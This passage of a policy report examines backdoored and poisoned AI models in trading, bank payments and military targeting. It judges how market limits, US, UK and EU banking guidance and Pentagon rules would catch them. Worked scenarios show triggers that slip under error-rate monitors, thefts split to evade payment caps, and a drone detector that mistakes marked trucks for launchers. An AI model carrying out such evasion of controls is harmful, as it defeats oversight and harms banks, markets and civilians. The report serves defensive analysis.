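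As buyers disappeared, the only bids left for some sell orders were placeholder quotes. Traders post these far from the market price to meet a duty to quote, and don't expect anyone to accept them. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m.

Each firm's pause was sensible on its own, but together the pauses removed the buyers that the market needed. A limit at one exchange also works poorly if orders can go elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, including Procter & Gamble's. These shares kept falling as orders moved to other venues that may have had fewer buyers, according to an account by CME Group, which owns the futures exchange.

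### Who caused the flash crash?

Officials identified the fund company as Waddell & Reed. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said its 75,000 contracts were only about 1 percent of the day's trading and that the market normally absorbed such sales easily. The share of a full day's trading is a poor measure of the effect, because the damage took minutes. In the 13 minutes to 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while all investors selling to reduce their exposure, apparently including Waddell & Reed, sold a net total of more than 80,000. The program was therefore a large part of the selling pressure, but probably less than half of it.

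It is also hard to blame the program alone, because it sold more than twice as many contracts per minute during the recovery as during the fall. The number of willing buyers must have mattered as much as the size of the sale. High-frequency traders contributed too, by selling about 2,000 contracts during four of the steepest minutes. The joint report describes a combination of a nervous market, a crude selling program and other programs' reactions.

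Deliberate deception may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but the size of his effect on the fall remains disputed. Investigators had detailed trading records and still took almost five years to bring charges. A backdoor in one of the trading programs could be harder to prove, because the records would show only that the program had placed unwise orders.

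### The limits in place now

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Brokers must block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a preset credit or capital threshold. Their systems must also catch apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. The chief executive must certify each year that these controls comply with the rule.

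The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. In its compliance review, Knight had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which wasn't what the rule required. The accident and the review both show that legally requiring a limit doesn't guarantee that the limit will work.

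Exchanges have their own limits. Soon after the flash crash, the SEC's chair described a plan to pause trading in an individual share if its price moved too far. Price bands later replaced those pauses. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. Exchanges also have a halt for the whole market.

| Limit | When it acts | What it does | Effect on an accident like Knight's |
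|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's check before trading | An order looks wrong or would breach a threshold | Blocks the order | Could stop it within seconds, if the threshold is tight |
| Price band | A share's price reaches the edge of its band | Prevents trades outside the band, and pauses the share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds | Helps only with shares whose prices move sharply |
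| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent from the previous day's close | Stops trading for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20 percent | Almost none, since the purchases and short sales were about equal |

The flash crash would have triggered the first market-wide halt under today's rules, because the main indices fell about 9 percent from the previous day's close. In 2010, the lowest threshold for a halt was 10 percent. Price bands would have prevented the one-cent trades.

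Price bands would have been much less useful to Knight. The SEC linked the firm's trades to price moves of more than 5 percent in 75 of the 154 stocks, so in the other 79, Knight could build up huge positions without moving the price that far. A firm needs a limit on its own orders to guard against faults in its software, since price bands protect other investors from extreme prices.

### Losses that set off no limit

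A backdoored trading model can lose money slowly enough to stay below a firm's daily loss limit. If the limit is $500,000 and the model loses $400,000 a day, the firm loses $100 million over 250 trading days without triggering an automatic stop. Adding a monthly loss limit would catch this sooner, but it would also stop legitimate strategies during an ordinary bad month.

Loans are a harder problem because no public price moves when a bank misjudges a borrower. Suppose a backdoored model rates borrowers with a 3 percent yearly risk of default as having a 2 percent risk. If the bank has lent them £10 billion and loses half of each loan that defaults, it would lose £50 million a year more than it had charged for. It would see no reason to pause the model until defaults started to rise. The losses could also be spread across several models, each within its own limit, which would make the combined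 risk harder to see.

After the flash crash, exchanges could cancel thousands of trades because they knew both parties and had rules for doing so. Payments can be impossible to reverse, since a thief who receives an instant payment may empty the account within a few minutes. Useful limits therefore act before the money leaves, such as a freeze on transfers to new recipients.

Some markets have no central exchange that could stop trading. In a June 2026 speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that AI could bring fast automated trading to assets that change hands less often, such as those traded directly between two firms (Adrian, 2026). Circuit breakers (automatic trading halts) and kill switches, which shut a trading system down, may work less well in these markets. If dozens of dealers trade a bond privately,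 pausing one sends sellers to the others.

A halt can also help an attacker who wants to disrupt trading. If a trigger made enough programs sell at once, the market-wide halt would limit the fall in prices but also stop everyone else from trading. An attacker who repeated the trigger after each halt could keep the market closed for much of a day.

### One model in many firms

A flaw in one firm's model can be partly offset by different mistakes at other firms, but only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose n firms each make an error of typical size s, and the correlation between any two firms' errors is ρ. The typical size of the combined error is

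s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If 100 firms each have a typical error of $10 million and the errors are independent, the total is about $100 million because many of the errors cancel out. If all the firms use the same flawed model in the same way, the correlation ρ is 1 and the total is $1 billion. Even a correlation of 0.25 gives about $507 million.

A shared backdoor could make the firms act together at a moment the attacker chooses. If the trigger is a phrase in a news report that all the models read, 100 firms could start selling within the same second. If each firm sold up to a $50 million limit, every order would pass its own firm's check, but the total would be $5 billion, more than the sale that took 20 minutes in 2010. The firms can't see one another's orders, so only a limit on the whole market would respond to the total.

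A pension fund and a hedge fund using the same model might make opposite trades because they have different holdings and goals. The programs in the flash crash, however, came from different firms and still amplified the fall because they all responded to the same prices and volumes. Using many suppliers would therefore reduce the danger from a shared backdoor, but it wouldn't remove the danger of programs reacting to each other.

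### What central banks know so far

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives the fullest official account of shared models. In its scenario, many banks build on the same open-source components, and an unknown error makes them all misprice credit. The banks later take losses together and cut lending. The Bank compares this with the 2008 crisis, when much of the financial system underestimated the same risks, though not because of AI. The paper also mentions data poisoning as a threat but doesn't analyse a case in which one poisoned model affects many firms.

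The Bank notes that open-source models can reduce dependence on a few large suppliers. But if most firms adopt the same free model, they share one set of weights even if they use many suppliers.

About half of the respondents to the Bank's 2024 survey said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used. Firms that trade by algorithm already used established methods such as decision trees, but autonomous AI trading did not appear to be widespread. More than a year later, Sarah Breeden, one of the Bank's deputy governors, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

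There is better evidence for the danger of shared suppliers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and disrupted some banking and payment services. The update was to ordinary software, and the failure was obvious at once. A backdoor in a shared model could also spread through an update, but without such an obvious failure.

Official warnings about AI trading agents that copy or provoke one another are still mostly scenarios. The Bank's 2025 paper says that when the IMF asked people in the industry about generative AI, their top concern was herding (many firms making the same trades) and market concentration. Their answers don't show how often herding happens. The paper also cites a counterargument from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The Board argues that AI might make investment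 managers' trades less alike by letting them offer more customised portfolios.

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The statements are compatible because the later one describes what agents could do.

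On 1 April 2026, the committee said firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could rise rapidly (Bruce, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Its November assessment considered how AI agents at different institutions might react to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

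Regulators are trying to replace some of these scenarios with experiments. Breeden says the Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of trading agents produce herding. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is also considering a wider stress test. Simulated agents may behave differently from agents trading real money, but researchers can run the same crash many times with and without a trading pause, which nobody could do in 2010. They could also plant a backdoor in some of the agents, though Breeden does not mention such a test.

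Adrian says the real test for AI in lending will be a credit downturn, because a model that does well in normal times may behave differently when defaults rise. A simulation can't fully replace that test. The FSB began consulting in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI.

The UK has legal powers over suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England says some providers of data and AI models could eventually fall under them. As of April 2026, the government had not named any supplier but expected to make its first decisions that year. Such oversight could make a major supplier's failure less likely or less damaging, but it would not by itself reveal a backdoor that the supplier doesn't know about.

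Breeden also raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. She doesn't say whether they would act automatically or wait for an official's decision. In 2010, the E-Mini fell 1.7 percent in 15 seconds, so a switch that required regulators to phone each other would probably have been too slow.

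## How bank supervisors assess model risk

Trading halts and order limits take effect when a program is already doing damage. Banks also check their models before and during use, and three US agencies advise them on how to do it: the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their current advice came with the Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is dated 17 April 2026 and replaces SR 11-7 from 2011.

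SR 26-2 covers unintentional errors and does not mention attackers, tampering or poisoned data. A bank could still catch a backdoor with some of the checks it describes, but mostly by carrying them out in ways the agencies leave optional.

### What the guidance covers

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the full text of SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This definition includes a program that estimates the probability of fraud, but excludes a spreadsheet that adds up columns and software that follows fixed rules, such as "hold every payment above $1 million".

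The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may need it too if they rely on many complex models or do business that community banks normally don't.

How thoroughly a bank should check a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for; a model that helps manage the bank's financial risks, for example, generally deserves more scrutiny than one that doesn't. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model and monitor changes in its performance or importance.

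A model's exposure measures what it normally does, which can differ a lot from what an attacker could do with it. Suppose a small model decides which payments from 50 long-standing corporate customers can skip a manual check. It handles 3,000 payments a month, so its exposure looks modest next to that of the main fraud model. But an attacker may prefer the small model if it can let a $5 million payment through, especially if the bank checks that model less.

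The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", which means that experts question a model throughout its life and get it changed where necessary. These experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model lacks independence. With backdoors, the knowledge is more likely to be missing, because someone who is excellent at spotting a biased sample of borrowers may never have looked for a backdoor's trigger.

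The guidance is not compulsory, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Under footnote 1, they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". An examiner therefore can't object to a skipped validation alone, but can object if skipping it endangered the bank. That danger is hard to show when a backdoor is dormant, because the model's record shows no failures from it until someone uses the trigger.

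SR 11-7 was also formally guidance, but it called for two safeguards that SR 26-2 omits. The first was controls on a model's code, so that only approved people could alter it and the bank logged every change. The second was contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. Large banks presumably keep both anyway for general security and continuity. Still, it is odd to drop them from the guidance on models, because a change log could show that someone had edited a fraud model after its approval, and a bank that suddenly distrusts its fraud model needs a replacement.

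### Twenty payments in ten million

A hypothetical bank with $80 billion in assets buys a fraud model from a vendor. The model scores 10 million payments a month, and the bank holds the suspicious ones for review. In a normal month, 10,000 payments are fraudulent. The model catches 9,000 of these and misses 1,000, worth an average of $2,000 each. The bank also holds 49,000 legitimate payments by mistake.

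Someone at the vendor has poisoned the training data, so a payment that carries a certain trigger always gets a low score. One month, criminals who have taken over several company accounts send 20 payments with the trigger, each worth $5 million. The error rate rises by

20 / 10,000,000 = 0.000002, or 0.0002 percentage points

and the bank loses 20 × $5 million = $100 million.

| Monthly figure | Normal month | Month with 20 triggered payments |
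|---|---|---|
| Errors of all kinds | 50,000 | 50,020 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 0.5002% |
| Share of fraudulent payments caught | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Value of missed fraud | $2 million | $102 million |

Nobody would notice the attack from the error rate. The share of fraudulent payments caught falls by about 0.2 percentage points, but chance alone would typically move that figure by about 0.3 points from one month to the next. The value of the missed fraud is 51 times its normal level, so a validator who measures missed fraud in dollars will see the attack.

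Validators under SR 26-2 first assess a model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, assumptions, choice of data and the developer's own tests. A backdoor doesn't change the design, and the vendor's documents will describe an ordinary training process, perhaps in good faith, since the vendor's managers may not know about the poisoning. Reviewing the data could help if the validators asked where each batch came from and who could have changed it. The agencies mention the quality and relevance of data, but not its custody.

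The agencies also suggest interpretability measures, which estimate how much each detail of a payment contributed to its score. For one of the 20 payments, such a measure might show that a harmless-looking detail outweighed a new recipient and an enormous amount. But validators would normally apply it to a sample of past payments, none of which contain the trigger.

Another suggestion, benchmarking against a different model, has the same weakness if the bank does it once on old data. It works much better on live payments or new loan applications. Suppose 2,000 payments a month exceed $1 million, and the second model flags 4 percent of those the first one passes. Staff would confirm about 80 payments a month by phone before releasing them, and those 80 would probably include the 20 fraudulent ones. SR 26-2 presents benchmarking as a way to assess a model's soundness, so a bank could follow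 the advice fully without running the second model on a live payment.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. The agencies expect it to reveal "material errors or persistent deviations" beyond a bank's own thresholds. Twenty missed fraudulent payments would fall below a threshold set as a number of errors, but would be material under one set as an amount of money. The agencies also list outlier analysis, which could pick out 20 very large payments to new recipients with unusually low scores. Whichever measure the bank uses, it learns the true outcome only when the companies notice that their money is missing, which might take three days, so the analysis can prevent a second theft but not the first.

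Ongoing monitoring checks whether changes in products, customers or markets have made a model unsuitable, but a backdoor involves no such change. If the bank's alarm is set at an error rate of 0.55 percent, it will go off only after 5,000 extra errors, and the criminals caused 20. An hourly alert on the total value of payments to new recipients would be far more useful, but the agencies let each bank decide what to measure and how often.

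Even an hourly alert is too slow if all 20 payments leave within 30 minutes. An automatic limit of $20 million an hour on payments to new recipients would let four through and save $80 million. The criminals could get around the limit by spreading the theft over at least five hours, but that would give staff more time to notice. They could also avoid the phone checks by sending just over 100 payments of slightly less than $1 million. The error rate would then rise by 0.001 percentage points, which is still far too little for anyone to see.

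SR 26-2 mentions limits on a model's use, but mainly as a temporary control for a bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete. In this example, the limits would protect the bank better than validation would, but the bank could lift them once validation was complete.

### When the model comes from a vendor

A bank that buys a model may not receive the code, the data or the method behind it. The agencies acknowledge this but say the same principles apply. They recommend that the bank or an outside party validate the product, learn about its design and development data, and keep monitoring it. The bank in the example could do all of this using only the documents and figures the vendor chose to provide.

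SR 26-2 gives more useful advice on customised products: a bank that adapts a vendor's model should evaluate the changes as part of validation. Some backdoors stay dormant until a buyer customises the model, so it makes sense to test the version the bank will use. However, the test still has to include the trigger to reveal a backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that for some models no practical test can reveal one. SR 26-2 does not recommend the checks on origin that engineers suggest, such as comparing a model with the original it was made from.

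The agencies also want banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods. Suppose a bank uses one model to detect fraud and another to confirm customers' identities, and the vendors built both from the same free pretrained model. If that pretrained model contains a backdoor, one trigger might defeat both checks. The agencies describe keeping an inventory of models as common practice. A bank whose inventory recorded which pretrained model each one was built from would at least know that the two checks weren't independent.

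The bank has a reasonable chance of catching the attack if it analyses results by payment value, runs a second model on live payments, or reviews who handled the training data. An audit of the design, a test on past payments and an alarm on the error rate are less likely to catch it, because they all depend on the fault showing up in ordinary use.

### The agent that releases the money

The fraud model in the example is a conventional statistical model, so SR 26-2 applies to it. The bank might then add an agent, built on a language model, that reads the fraud score and the customer's messages and decides whether to release the payment. Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI as "not within the scope of this guidance" because both are new and changing quickly, so the guidance doesn't cover the part of the system that can send the money.

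Agents are still subject to control under the footnote, which leaves each bank to decide, through its own risk management and governance, what controls suit a tool that the guidance doesn't cover. The footnote also confirms that the principles still apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, argues that SR 11-7 suited language models badly but that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, a model had a named owner and an independent validator. Agents often work in chains, with one agent's output becoming the next one's input, so a bad decision can spread before anyone is clearly responsible for it. The piece cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87 percent of later decisions within four hours. The piece gives no details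 of the test, so the figure is a poor guide to what would happen in a bank.

Suppose the bank's payment agent has a backdoor and sends $5 million to a criminal. The model-risk team never validated the agent, because SR 26-2 doesn't cover agents. The security team sees an authorised program using its own password to do its usual job, with no sign of a break-in. The team that manages suppliers has reviewed the vendor's finances, contract and security certificates, as the agencies' 2023 third-party guidance recommends, and found them in order. All three teams have done their work properly, but none was responsible for checking whether the agent might respond to a trigger.

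A bank can close this gap without new rules by making one person responsible for the whole agent, including its model, permissions and supplier, and giving that person the authority to suspend it. Many banks probably haven't done this. The same opinion piece cites a Deloitte report on companies in general, not only banks, in which nearly three-quarters planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years and 21 percent had a mature way of governing them.

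Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues for flexibility. Validating a system before use is nearly impossible when its vendor keeps updating it and its users keep applying it to new problems, so fixed rules would soon be out of date. Doing without AI is also risky. Criminals can use AI to find software flaws without approval, and a bank whose validation rules keep it from using similar tools for defence may be less safe. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance and supported the agencies' plan to ask for comments on AI, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports.

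Research on backdoors supports part of this argument, since detectors in the US intelligence programme on trojans often failed on unfamiliar models. If the agencies had required the best scanner of 2021, banks might now be running it on models it can't analyse.

But the agencies could add one sentence advising banks to consider deliberate tampering with a model or its data, and still be flexible about methods, such as which scanner to use. And if validation before use really is close to impossible, that is a reason for stricter limits on what an agent can do once it is running.

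### What supervisors did later in 2026

In April, the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Agencies use such requests to gather evidence and opinions from banks and the public, often before issuing new guidance. This one would cover model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. Goodwin saw the plan as a sign that formal guidance was coming, and reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted to know whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future". By early December, the agencies did not appear to have issued the request.

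Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) cited six people in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* who said banking regulators were doing more to contain AI's risks. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

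The most important later step came on 4 November, when the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. Following an executive order, the document uses "super intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't mean that banks are using anything smarter than people. The framework covers uses including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection.

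The OCC bases its approach on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The rule-based agent might not count as a model under SR 26-2. The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may justify less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

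Several of the OCC framework's suggestions would help with the 20 payments. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover average performance and also "low-frequency events that could cause material harm", which describes the theft almost exactly. Security controls may extend to the integrity of data and models, and a bank may treat an agent's permissions as something an attacker could exploit. When a bank rates the risk of a use, it could consider whether the action is reversible and where the model came from.

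For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also test how it would detect, contain and suspend a failing system. Knight Capital had no such procedure in 2012. The OCC describes human-on-the-loop control as active monitoring by someone with the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. An employee who sees a list of payments ten minutes after an AI agent has sent them would not meet that description.

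The framework covers model risk, security and suppliers in one document, which answers much of the critics' complaint about gaps. Its weakness is that it is only a resource for examiners. It creates no expectations for banks, which don't have to use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC also supervises only some US banks. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of all US banks, often alongside a federal agency, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

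Examiners also need to be able to act on what they find. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, arguing that they could hamper oversight of AI risks. Such limits matter more for backdoors than for most faults, because an examiner would usually have to object to weak controls before any loss occurs. The federal agencies left AI agents out of their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

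### Rules that name poisoning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses the threat much more directly. According to the text Mishcon de Reya reproduces, high-risk AI systems must have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data (data poisoning) or on pretrained components (model poisoning). The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page separates these attacks from ordinary errors and faults, which a system must also withstand, whereas SR 26-2 does not make this distinction.

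Banks don't yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* confirms that credit scoring is one of those uses.

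Annex III of the EU AI Act lists AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. The model in the payment example would therefore fall outside the best-known legal rule against poisoned models, even though it protects far more money than many loan models do. A model that assesses only companies would also fall outside the Annex III entry.

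Most of the duties under Article 15 fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so the provider in the cryptographers' example, who sells loan approvals, would be certifying that its model was free of the backdoor it had planted. The rule is more useful against an outsider who poisons an honest provider's data, because the provider then has both a duty and a reason to look for the tampering.

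It is also unclear what a supplier would have to do. European standards bodies were supposed to write technical standards, and a company that followed them would be presumed to comply with the law. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, but the December 2027 date applies even if those are late. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The phrase "where appropriate" could mean that a supplier must scan every pretrained model, or only that it must record where each one came from.

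A fraud model in an EU bank is subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers information technology risks in finance. DORA does not mention poisoned models, but its definition of risk is broad enough to include them. Banks must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Some institutions, chosen by supervisors, must also undergo a more demanding test at least every three years, in which specialists imitate real attackers. These specialists usually try to break into systems. A bank could also ask them to plant a backdoor in a copy of its fraud model and see whether its validators noticed, which would test the people and procedures as well as the software.

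DORA also requires banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. A bank with a working plan could switch off a suspect fraud model sooner, because it would have a replacement. A bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of the incident. This notice could help warn other banks that use the same model, but a bank can't report an incident until someone notices it, which takes three days in the payment example.

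### The UK, Singapore and the US Treasury

The UK's equivalent of SR 26-2 is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Like SR 26-2, it addresses model error, not sabotage, but it covers a payment agent more fully.

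SS1/23 defines a model's output as either quantitative or qualitative, so a language model's written answer can qualify. It also asks banks to consider applying the same standards to complex fixed rules that strongly affect business decisions, which SR 26-2 leaves out. A bank must make a named senior manager accountable for its whole approach to model risk, which partly answers the critics' question about who is responsible for an agent. SS1/23 also treats restrictions on a model's use as a normal way to reduce risk. These provisions would not lead a validator to look for a backdoor's trigger, but they would easily accommodate a cap on the value of payments a model can release.

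Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it, including how much it does without human involvement. The small model in the earlier example, which lets payments from 50 customers skip a manual check, would score higher on this scale than on one based mainly on portfolio size. Protection against a backdoor would depend on how each institution carried out the proposed controls over data, testing, security and suppliers.

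The US Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released on 19 February 2026, takes a more detailed approach, with 230 control objectives on governance, validation, monitoring and suppliers, according to Abacus' *AI Regulation Update 2026* (2026). The framework is voluntary, though Abacus expects auditors to adopt it as a standard. A long checklist can keep a bank from overlooking a subject such as the origin of its training data. It can also encourage staff to record that a control exists without asking whether it would stop an attack, a flaw similar to one in Knight Capital's compliance review.

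Most financial authorities have so far preferred general guidance to detailed rules. *In data we trust?* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares China, the EU, Singapore, the UK and the US and finds that authorities mostly extend their existing guidance on data, models, security and suppliers to AI. It warns that guidance written for earlier technology may not fit generative AI, and that banks and supervisors often can't see what data an AI supplier has used.

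They propose that supervisors expect more openness about data provenance, which would help more against backdoors than another accuracy test. If the vendor in the payment example had to show who handled each batch of training records, the bank could examine the batches that a single employee had been able to change. It could also ask the vendor to retrain the model without those batches and compare how the two versions scored the largest payments.

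## How armed forces approve AI systems

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons mention attackers, unlike US guidance on bank models. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), lists "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the possible causes of failure that developers must guard against. A backdoor planted by a supplier fits that description. However, the directive doesn't explain how to find one, and its most demanding review applies only to some weapons.

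The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or kept the revision internal.

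### Which systems the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may first find, track and rank possible targets. Both kinds must go through testing. Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

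| System | Covered by the directive? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks vehicles on its own | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Yes | No |
| Supervised system that defends a base or ship with people on it against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Autonomous jammer that disrupts enemy equipment without physical force | Yes | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
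| Separate software that recommends targets | Apparently not | No |

A battery like Patriot would probably be exempt from senior review as a supervised defensive system, even though Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

Decision-support systems are harder to classify. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to leave out software like Maven. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking them. The same backdoored detector could therefore be subject to weapons testing on an armed drone but not in a headquarters that sends target lists to pilots, where general cybersecurity rules would still apply.

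The House Armed Services Committee wants to close this gap through its version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change", which supports the view that the current directive doesn't cover mission-planning software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

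### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A commander can exercise this judgement beforehand, by deciding where to send a drone, for how long and against which kinds of target, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

The 2023 revision kept this phrase from the 2012 version. CNAS (2023), a US think tank that annotated the new text, notes that the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the Pentagon for leaving the phrase unclear. The vagueness is useful because a ship's defences against a missile that is seconds away need a different kind of supervision from a drone that searches for an hour. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show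 that a particular design breaks the rule.

Careful judgement before using a weapon offers little protection against a backdoor. A commander who sends a drone over a road expects it to attack tanks and spare buses, because it did so in tests. If a trigger makes the drone attack buses, the commander may have decided carefully and still been wrong about what it would do.

The directive's limits on time and area are more useful against backdoors. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. A backdoor in the target-recognition model can't override such a limit if separate software enforces it.

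Suppose a commander has 12 drones that can each attack one vehicle within a small area over 20 minutes. If the commander releases them all at once and they all encounter a trigger, they could make 12 wrong strikes. Releasing three at a time and checking their video before sending more would limit the wrong strikes to three. But four groups would take at least 80 minutes, and an enemy missile launcher could fire or drive away in that time.

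The directive requires developers only to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which leaves the department to decide what is acceptable. The department can measure ordinary errors and set an acceptable rate for them, but it cannot do the same for a backdoor because the enemy decides how often to use the trigger.

### A backdoored detector goes through approval

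Suppose the US Army orders a drone that finds and attacks missile launchers on its own. The contractor takes a free pretrained detector and fine-tunes it on military images. Someone has already planted a backdoor in the free model, and it makes the finished detector classify any truck with a certain marking as a launcher.

The first chance to catch the backdoor comes when the Army writes the requirements. If the contract requires only 95 percent accuracy, the contractor may never have to reveal which model it started from. The Army could also require the original model, the training data, and a record of who changed each. Before formal development, the senior reviewers must verify that the test plans account for possible interference by "unauthorized parties". They could refuse approval until the contract requires these records.

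The next checks cover data and suppliers. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published advice on securing the data used in AI. They recommend tracking where data came from and using checksums and digital signatures to detect changes. These measures could expose someone who tampered with the contractor's images, but they wouldn't reveal this backdoor, which was in the free model before the contractor downloaded it. If the Army knew which public model the contractor had used, it could compare the contractor's detector with one built from a different model, but only test images with the marking would show a difference.

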